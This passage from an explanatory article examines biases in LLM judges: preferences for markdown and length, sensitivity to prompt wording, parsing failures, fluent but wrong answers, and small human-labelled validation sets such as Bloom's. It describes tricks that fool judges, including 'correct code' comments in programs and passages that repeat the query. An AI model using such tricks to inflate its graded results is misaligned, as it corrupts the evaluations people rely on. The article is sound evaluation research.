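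|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 |

Four of the five judges clearly prefer markdown. GPT-4o's score of 0.10 could be chance, since the margin of error with 50 pairs is between 0.2 and 0.3 if ties are rare. Soumik didn't measure how much verdicts on these pairs change between repeated runs, but random changes would favour markdown and prose equally often, so they can't produce a score of 0.76.

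The preference for markdown depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time in mathematics, but their scores in creative writing were 0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred prose in creative writing (−0.45) and slightly in coding (−0.15). Each figure covers only ten questions. The pattern would fit judges having learned where structure helps, and Soumik acknowledges that they may be responding to a real improvement in the readability of technical answers.

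Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A more elaborate method that combined reasoning, five criterion scores and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also raised Claude's markdown score slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree more with people on a benchmark without becoming less sensitive to format.

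### Two annotators and 30 pairs

To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each compared the two versions of 30 answers. One chose markdown in 63% of cases and the other in 50%, or 57% overall. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had picked the first answer every time.

With 60 verdicts, the standard error is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 60) = 0.064, which gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points, or a range of roughly 44% to 70%. The annotators may therefore have had no preference or a fairly strong one.

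This calculation treats the 60 verdicts as independent, although they cover only 30 pairs. This has little effect on the margin because the annotators agreed on just 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. If they had agreed on every pair, there would effectively be 30 verdicts and the margin would be 18 points.

The 13-point margin applies only to these two annotators on similar pairs. The margin for readers in general is unknown, and this is the larger uncertainty. Two people can't show how much preferences vary in a wider group, and one of them designed the study.

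On the same 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama called about 23% of the pairs a tie, which the annotators never did. Counting each tie as half a vote raises Llama's rate to 85% and GPT-4o's to 57%, the same as the annotators'. The Gemini and Claude rates are well above the annotators' range, so those judges probably overrate markdown compared with these two people.

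Two details make the size of the gap less certain. With Llama as the judge, markdown leads by 70 points on these 30 pairs but by 40 points on all 50 pairs in both orders, which suggests that the comparison with people may have used only the order with markdown first. The annotators also saw formatted headings and bold text, whereas a language model receives the raw symbols. A judge's preference for markdown can't come from how the page looks, although the judge may have learned it from people who saw the formatted page.

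### Length in edited answers

The length scores are less certain than the markdown scores. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which would be statistically significant only if Claude had called a tie on at least about 80% of the pairs. The 0.56 gap between Llama and Claude does show that judges differ, but the data don't establish that Claude prefers shorter answers. With reasoning, Claude's score was slightly positive.

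(One of the paper's listed claims has all five judges preferring the shorter version. That conflicts with its own results table, which supplies the figures above.)

Answer order may also contribute to the length scores. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and Soumik didn't repeat these pairs in the other order. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a length score of 34/50 − 16/50 = +0.36. Soumik found almost no position bias when both answers were identical, but identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie. If the position bias of 0.125 that Norman and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the first answer, it would account for about 0.09 of Flash's length score of 0.24.

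In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. The longer answer in those pairs is the unpadded original, so the score isn't purely a measure of preference for padding.

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases, which Soumik takes as evidence that they recognise real completeness. But the complete answer was always longer and always came first, so a judge that chose only by length or only by position would have done equally well.

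### Correlations close to zero

Norman and colleagues found almost no length preference in 21 judges on MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges had correlations below 0.005. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but caution that they tested only one grading prompt.

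The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the result depends on how the calculation handles the swap. Suppose one answer is 100 words longer and the judge prefers it both times:

| Order | Verdict (+1 for the first answer) | Length difference, updated after the swap | Length difference, not updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | +1 | +100 | +100 |
| Longer answer second | −1 | −100 | +100 |

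If the length difference changes sign along with the verdict, the correlation is positive, as it should be. If it keeps its original sign, the two rows cancel out, and a judge that always picked the longer answer would have a correlation of zero. Norman and colleagues don't state which method they used.

Other figures suggest that the orders may have cancelled out. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people on roughly 83% of the pairs that people didn't call a tie. If a judge's disagreements are unrelated to length, it should pick the longer answer in 0.70 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.17 = 63% of cases. The correlation between its verdict and which answer is longer would then be about 0.26. Using the length difference instead of a longer-or-shorter label would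 probably lower that correlation, but is unlikely to lower it as far as 0.003.

The correlations are also closer to zero than would usually be expected by chance. With 2,391 pairs, a judge with no length preference would typically show a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02, positive or negative. If the two orders did cancel out, the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself would still produce random correlations of around 0.005, and the 21 reported values average 0.003.

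Even if the calculation is correct, it doesn't necessarily conflict with Soumik's results. The answers in each of Soumik's length pairs differ in length by a factor of almost three and were meant to have the same content, while natural MT-Bench answers differ in many ways. A judge could favour padding and still show no correlation if the longer natural answers were often worse for other reasons. The correlation also doesn't cover markdown, which had the largest effects in Soumik's results.

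### Length preferences of judges and people

For natural answers, comparing judges with people on the same pairs is more useful. In the PRIMEAPE data, Mikhailov and colleagues found that 12 judges preferred the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average and human annotators 60.2%, with ties counted as half, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. If longer answers are often more complete, that affects both figures, so taking the difference removes much of the effect.

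The excess averages 4.7 percentage points, but it ranges from −2.0 for Phi-4-mini to +9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B and +11.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned towards shorter answers in Soumik's test, has an excess of +6.6 here. GPT-5's is +3.7 overall but −4.4 in English. A single correction for all judges would therefore be too strong for some and too weak for others.

For overall quality, the excess was −0.2 points when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. By criterion, it was largest for naturalness (+6.5) and smallest for relevance (+1.4). In Hindi, annotators chose longer answers 77% of the time, more often than the judges did.

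Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of extra words. Ties also complicate the comparison, because the judges called far fewer of them than the annotators did. For example, if annotators call 50 of 100 pairs a tie and choose the longer answer in 30 of the other 50, their rate of preferring the longer answer is (30 + 25) / 100 = 55%, counting each tie as half. A judge that never calls a tie and chooses the longer answer 60% of the time shows an excess of 5 points, even though the annotators also chose the longer answer in 60% of the pairs they decided. But when annotators called a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, so the judges do seem to use length when people see little difference.

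### How formatting sways human votes

People respond to presentation too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. They examined how votes related to the answers' formatting, controlling for which models wrote them.

An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise equal answers, that raises the chance of a win from 50% to about 54%. Headings raised the odds by 9.1%, lists by 6.6% and emoji by 3.5%, while code blocks had no clear effect.

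These features often occur together and in longer answers, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. When length and language features were included, the increase in odds associated with bold fell to 11.0%, compared with 8.3% for length and 16.8% for varied vocabulary. A judge's apparent preference for formatting could likewise be partly a preference for other qualities that well-formatted answers tend to have.

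The association with bold also varied by task. It was 38.9% for advice and 28.1% for code, but −11.8% for translation, where emphasis has little use, though the translation figure could be due to chance. The association was 15.8% when users voted after a single turn of conversation and 3.1% when they voted after several. People who look longer at the answers may rely less on bold text, but the data can't show this because users chose whether to continue.

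The study can't show whether formatting wins votes because it helps readers or because it makes an answer look better than it is. An experiment like Soumik's, with many more annotators, could distinguish these explanations by also testing whether readers understand the formatted version better.

### Regression corrections for length and style

Two corrections from 2024 try to remove the effect of presentation from rankings: length control for AlpacaEval's LLM verdicts and style control for LMArena's human votes. As Zilinskas and colleagues explain, style control adapts AlpacaEval's method to comparisons among many models. It works as follows:

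1. For each pair of answers, measure features such as length and the number of headings, lists and bold phrases.
2. Subtract answer B's value from answer A's and divide by the standard deviation of these differences.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the winner from both the models and the feature differences.
4. Rank the models by their own coefficients, which describe how they would do if the two answers had the same measured style.

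The formula is

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + Σ γ(f) × Δ(f)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. β is a model's strength, Δ(f) is the standardised difference in feature f, and γ(f) is the weight of that feature. Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to length alone and estimates each model's win rate against a base model as if both had written equally long answers.

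Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B and uses one standard deviation more bold text. Its log-odds of winning are ln(60/40) = 0.405. If that much extra bold text raises the odds by 19%, its weight is ln(1.19) = 0.174. That leaves 0.405 − 0.174 = 0.231 for the difference in strength, or a win rate of about 56%. On the usual arena scale, A's lead falls from 70 rating points to 40.

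The correction assumes that a feature has the same effect for every model and every question. The French results on translation, advice and longer conversations make this doubtful. It also assumes that the measured features are not proxies for quality. If a model adds headings mainly when it has a well-organised argument, the regression will attribute the argument's effect to the headings, and the correction will then remove that effect from the ranking. Length is the hardest feature to correct for, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more.

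Style control can greatly change a ranking. Compar:IA applies it by default, and on 27 July 2026 it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. LMArena also publishes a style-controlled ranking. In the research data, ratings corrected only for formatting had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals. When the correction also included length and language features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

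It is unclear whether the corrected ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less with each benchmark than the raw ranking did, though none of the differences was conclusive. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 with all features included. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see which results depend on the correction.

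To use this method on an LLM judge, a developer has to fit the weights to that judge's own verdicts, because weights fitted to human votes reflect only what influences people. The developer also has to decide how much of the effect of presentation to remove. Length and style control remove all of it, but a developer who wants the judge to match people should remove only the part that exceeds people's own preference. If people choose longer answers 60% of the time for good reasons, correcting the judge to 50% would introduce an error.

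### Rewording the grading prompt

The wording of the grading prompt can also change a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate". Each judge received every item twice with one wording and twice with another. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between verdicts under different wordings minus the agreement under the same wording.

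Four judges' ratings of how coherent a summary is, on a scale from 1 to 5, show why the subtraction matters:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 points |
| Claude Haiku | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 points |

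Llama gives identical ratings when the same prompt is repeated, but a third of them change when the prompt is reworded. DeepSeek shows the smallest difference between repeated and reworded prompts, but it is the least stable of the four judges because its ratings change for a third of the summaries even when the wording stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude results where agreement under the same wording is below 90%.

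Averaged over the remaining judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual correctness, 4.5 for choosing the preferred of two answers and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Judges from the same developer may share a weakness, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped them by developer. With this grouping, only the effects for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded the researchers' two-point threshold.

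A five-point scale gives a judge more room to change its answer than a yes-or-no question. That is only part of the explanation, because coherence still had the largest effect when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scale to two categories.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took existing grading prompts for tasks such as dialogue, question answering and summaries, and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. Five judge models then graded the same material with all five versions at a temperature close to 0. The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of ratings.

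The judges' kappa was 0.89 across five runs with an unchanged prompt. Across the five versions of the prompt, it averaged 0.40 in the results table, although the text reports a fall to 0.24. Ten human annotators who worked from the same set of prompts reached 0.80. The judges agreed most when checking whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence (0.69), and less when rating general quality on a ten-point scale (0.28) or overall dialogue quality (0.26). Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 as complete disagreement, so the ten-point results look worse than they would on a measure that gives partial credit for close scores.

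Some of these changes may be reasonable responses to a different question. For example, one new prompt replaces "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", but a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. People who compared pairs of prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for differences in meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have people check their prompt pairs for equivalence, so their results have the same uncertainty.

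### Rankings and averages across prompts

A change in individual scores doesn't always change a ranking. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models with each of the five prompt versions. When the judge graded the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, 43.3% of ranking positions changed between prompts, but none changed when it graded everyday dialogue on a ten-point scale.

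One would expect the opposite from the agreement figures, since kappa was higher for correctness (0.47) than for the ten-point scale (0.28). This is probably because a ranking also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If four models answer almost the same number of questions correctly, a few changed verdicts can reorder them.

Prompt wording can also change how judges rank against each other. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked the 12 judges by their agreement with people under each of three prompts, separately for 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of the 35. A claim that one judge is better than another therefore needs evidence from more than one prompt, unless the gap is large.

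Averaging over several wordings improves agreement with people. The table shows the correlation between human scores and the judges' scores on the three datasets where Subasic and colleagues had human ratings:

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five prompts | Majority score only | Majority score, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
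| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend using the score that more than half of the prompts produce, but on tasks with more than two possible grades, only 58.7% of cases had such a score. The "majority score only" column seems to leave out the items without one, which are probably the hardest to grade. The last column uses the average for those items, and its results are better than a plain average on one dataset and worse on two. A plain average of all five prompts is the safer choice when every item needs a score.

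The gain may not come from the different wordings. Five verdicts together are usually less noisy than one, even with the same prompt, and Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two approaches at equal cost. Repeating a prompt would add little at a temperature close to 0, but at a higher temperature it might produce much of the same gain.

### Unreadable replies

Some apparent changes in a judge's verdict occur because the scoring program fails to read the reply. The program usually looks for a verdict in a set format, such as a single letter, and may find none if the judge writes a sentence first, refuses to answer or reaches its output limit. If the evaluation counts a missing verdict as wrong or as a disagreement, a formatting problem looks like poor judgment.

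In the PRIMEAPE tests, only 76.9% of replies followed the requested format exactly, but a more flexible program recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. A strict program would therefore have discarded many verdicts that a person could easily read.

Missing verdicts can also make a new prompt look better than it is. Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges to explain each verdict before giving it. For the three judges that most often returned unusable replies, the accuracy score rose by 7.0 points on average, while the share of usable verdicts rose by 10.9 percentage points. For the other nine judges, the average gain was zero. Much of the apparent improvement in judgment probably came from the program being able to read more of the replies.

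Unreadable replies affect measures of stability in the same way. In the data from Bellibatlu and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B agreed with itself 99.6% of the time when choosing between two answers and 90.4% of the time when choosing between two passages. None of its replies were unreadable in the first task and 9.2% were in the second, which accounts for almost exactly the difference in agreement. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests to compare passages and gave unreadable replies to another 22.4%, so its 58.4% agreement across wordings is a poor measure of how consistently it judges relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from unreadable replies, which makes such cases visible. A better parser can recover verdicts from some unreadable replies, but not from refusals, because they contain none.

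## Fluent answers that are wrong

Fluency is how well a text reads, including its grammar, tone and flow. Formatting is only the layout, and correctness is whether an answer is true and does what the user asked. A fluent paragraph with no formatting can still give the wrong dose of a drug.

A judge can compare how two answers read without knowing the subject. To tell which one is correct, it usually has to solve the problem or at least check each step. If it can't, it has to rely mostly on how the answers read. Fluent errors should therefore mislead weak judges more than strong ones, and any judge should do worst on questions it can't answer itself.

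### Factual errors and bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested judges on deliberately flawed answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and Wu and Aji edited them where necessary. The versions varied in length, factual errors and language errors. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major factual errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The version with grammatical mistakes gives sound advice in broken English.

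GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers compared all the versions in both orders, making 66 × 2 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of these comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
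|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate factual errors more favourably than brevity or bad grammar, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors 90 Elo points above answers with grammatical mistakes, which corresponds to a 63% win rate, and Claude-1 rated them 75 points higher. Crowd workers rated the two almost equally, while experts rated the ungrammatical answers 216 points higher.

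Both LLM judges preferred a longer answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, but they preferred the short correct answer to a longer one with major errors. Only the crowd raters preferred the longer answer even when its errors were major. The grading prompt asked for detail, so some preference for longer answers was to be expected. It did not list grammar as a criterion. Each expert rating is based on only about 33 comparisons, so small gaps between expert ratings mean little.

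### Rating accuracy separately

To address this, Wu and Aji ask about accuracy, helpfulness and language in separate queries and give each its own Elo rating. This reversed GPT-4's ordering. On accuracy, the ungrammatical answers scored 1018, while those with major errors scored 794. The short correct answers (1158) also moved ahead of the longer ones with several minor errors (993). The crowd workers were still indecisive.

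Language still seemed to influence GPT-4's accuracy ratings. The ungrammatical answers had no planned factual errors, yet GPT-4 rated their accuracy 182 points below that of the clean correct answers, and also below that of clean answers with one minor factual error (1120). Broken grammar can obscure a claim, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain.

### LLMBar and good answers to the wrong question

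*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers, of which 100 are natural and 319 adversarial. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other departs from it but often reads better.

For the largest group of adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and found a similar but different one. A weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger source answered the other, so the answer to the wrong instruction is the more polished of the two. They then discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, which partly explains ChatGPT's below-chance results, and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled adversarial pairs.

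With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 73.1% of adversarial pairs. Adding rules that told it to put instruction-following first raised this to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. A 2024 follow-up, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, found that models fine-tuned as judges did worse than guessing on these pairs.

Recent results vary widely with the model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports accuracy on all 419 pairs of 90.0% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 (interval 86.8% to 92.5%), 67.8% for Qwen3-32B and 46.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-4's accuracy with its best 2023 prompt works out at about 87% on the full set, so the best result has improved only modestly, although GPT-4 needed a more elaborate prompt. If GLM-5.1 got 95 of the 100 natural pairs right, its accuracy on the adversarial pairs would be about 88%, below the experts'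 95% agreement.

Small judges still struggle with the adversarial pairs. *VERA* (2026) tests a method for periodically updating a judge. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter judge improved from 60% to 65% on these pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter judge improved from 57% to 70%.

### JudgeBench and the limits of the judge's own ability

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can find an error when style gives little help. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions that had at least one correct and one incorrect answer. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style, so the benchmark doesn't measure how strongly fluency misleads a judge.

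GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a prompt that asked it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, but a judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, because it has to choose correctly with the two answers shown in both orders.

Tan and colleagues also asked four models to solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. They conclude that judging and solving ability are highly correlated. The similarity between these scores is less informative than it seems, because the two tasks have different chance rates and the overall figures hide large gaps within subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% and judged 75% correctly.

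Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when it judged new pairs of answers that it had written itself. The new pairs covered only questions that Claude got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Judges from early 2026 do much better on the original pairs. Norman and colleagues report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 81.2% for GPT-5.4 and 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because GPT-4o also scores higher than it did then, at 66.7%. The accuracy figures probably leave out ties, as on MT-Bench. Judging from the kappas (0.84 and 0.88), counting ties as errors would give Gemini and Opus roughly 92% and 94%.

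The improvement is real, but the pairs contain mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. A current judge grading a current model's hardest answers may be in much the same position as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was when grading its own.

### Code that claims to be correct

Code can also look better than it is. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, 2,000 programs in all. They then applied six kinds of edit that leave a program's function unchanged. Four add comments claiming, respectively, that the code is correct, that an expert wrote it, that a beginner wrote it, and that it performs a different task. Another replaces variable names with random letters, and the last inserts a function that the program never uses.

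Of the edits that made judges more likely to pass a program, the comment "correct code" had the largest effect. The results for Python were:

| Judge | Correct programs passed | Incorrect programs passed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% → 92% | 37% → 49% | 0.48 → 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% → 88% | 37% → 48% | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% → 83% | 19% → 35% | 0.45 → 0.48 |
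| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% → 83% | 17% → 42% | 0.33 → 0.41 |

The comment mainly makes the judges more lenient, although Moon and colleagues present the effect as a loss of robustness. Youden's J, calculated here from the pass rates they report, changes little and even rises for two judges. The leniency still distorts a comparison if only some models add such comments, because those models' pass rates rise without any improvement in their code.

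A comment describing the wrong task impairs judging more. The share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted fell from 86.5% to 59.8%, and Claude's J for Python fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Random 24-letter variable names, which make code harder for people to read, usually made the judges more lenient. Automatically removing comments before judging would eliminate four of the six problems. The study didn't test any 2026 judges, so the size of these effects in current models is unknown.

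### Search results with the query pasted in

Search engines need judgments of whether a passage answers a query, and LLMs increasingly supply them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that people had graded from 0 to 3. The models graded 45% to 67% of the passages higher than people did, and only 5% to 12% lower.

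Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and in expanded form. The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects on the grades, so voice seems not to matter. Summaries received lower grades. Expansion tended to raise low grades and sometimes lowered high ones, but random variation would produce the same pattern, since a grade of 0 can only rise and a grade of 3 can only fall. Gemini, rather than a person, also checked that the rewrites preserved the meaning, so a summary could have lost the detail that answered the query.

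A second experiment gives clearer evidence of surface matching. Yu and colleagues added one sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version said in different words that the fish keep growing, and another just repeated the query. The judges mostly gave a grade of 1 or 2 to passages with a real answer. When the added sentence repeated the query, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were relatively resistant.

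The judges' confidence didn't reveal these kinds of mistakes. On one of the two datasets, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. If a person checked only the low-confidence verdicts, they would therefore miss many errors.

### Reference answers

When a judge can't solve a problem itself, it can compare the response with a correct reference answer. In *RAVEL* (2026), a study of LLM writing, the reference was the most important part of the judge's set-up. Without it, the judge agreed with human preferences on only 56% of pairs when the task was to write a complete text.

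The judge can also write the reference itself, but this helps less. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, self-written references raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.8% to 82.6%. They can't supply knowledge the judge lacks, and a wrong one may reinforce the judge's mistake.

References from other sources can also be wrong or incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references mark down correct answers the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't correct errors they all share.

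Two studies that gave judges false references got apparently opposite results. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges followed a deliberately false solution and sometimes gave correct student answers almost no marks. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which used factual questions, judges often ignored a false reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. A plausible explanation is that the judges had learned the answers to the factual questions but were less confident about the physics problems.

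A judge that ignores a false reference could also reject a true one, for example about an event after its training. Prompts such as the one in *VerifyBench* (2025) tell the judge to rely only on the reference and not check the answer itself. *Judging Against the Reference* found that common prompting remedies didn't solve the problem.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning helps a judge most when the judge can use it to solve the problem. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. Models like o3-mini are trained to reason, which is different from asking an ordinary model to explain itself before giving a verdict.

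On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, asking GPT-4 for an explanation lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer in its explanations. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which covers 20 datasets, also found that this kind of prompting did not consistently improve agreement with people.

More reasoning effort makes little difference when most items are easy. On an accuracy-checking task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges scored 96.5% at the default effort and 96.4% at low effort.

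### Letting a program decide

When a program checks the answer, fluency doesn't affect the verdict, but programs make other mistakes. An exact-match check rejects a correct answer worded differently from the reference, and tests can miss a bug. Tan and colleagues found correct answers that the automatic checker had rejected over small formatting differences.

A common compromise is to use a program first and the judge second. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program compares mathematical answers symbolically, and the judge grades only those whose reference is a free-form description. For search questions, the judge grades only answers that failed an exact match. It can't reject answers that the program accepted, so it can err only by passing a wrong answer or by failing a correct one that the program had also rejected.

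### Errors that remain in strong judges

A high average can hide poor results on difficult items. In the accuracy-checking task, judges were right on about 64% of the items classed as ambiguous. At the default reasoning effort, these items accounted for 504 of the 623 errors, and 79% of the 504 were too lenient. Some of the gold labels for these items may be debatable.

LLM judges also miss subtle bugs. When GPT-5 judged its own programs, it marked 38% of the failed tests as passed. Reference answers and tests can catch many of these errors, but much open-ended writing has neither.

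Long syntheses are particularly hard to check. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge reversed the experts' ranking, giving the human-written reviews an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490. The judge agreed moderately with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but had trouble distinguishing good analysis from plausible but incorrect statements. *LitReview Arena* suggests that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fluency from the judge's general preference for familiar text.

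## What a small hand-labelled set can establish

People find errors like these only by checking the judge's verdicts, and they usually check a small sample. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. In 13 of them no human expert checked the judge, in 21 between one and four experts did, and only five studies used 20 or more experts. A few dozen labels are enough to reject a poor judge, but they leave a wide margin of error around a good judge's score and give almost no information about rare failures.

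### Bloom's 40 transcripts

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as sycophancy or sabotage. It generates scenarios, runs them with the model under test, and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, checked the judge after settling its prompt. They picked 40 transcripts from across the score range, scored them by hand and had 11 models score them too. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each model's scores and their own. (An appendix mentions 12 judges, probably because the published chart has a twelfth row for the human scores.)

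A rank correlation compares orderings. Each rater's scores become ranks, and without ties the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a transcript's two ranks and n is the number of transcripts. If two raters order five transcripts identically except that one neighbouring pair is swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a margin of 1.96/√(n − 3). For r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and the margin is 0.32. Converting the two ends back gives 0.75 to 0.92. The correlations below come from Anthropic's chart, and the intervals follow from the formula:

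| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

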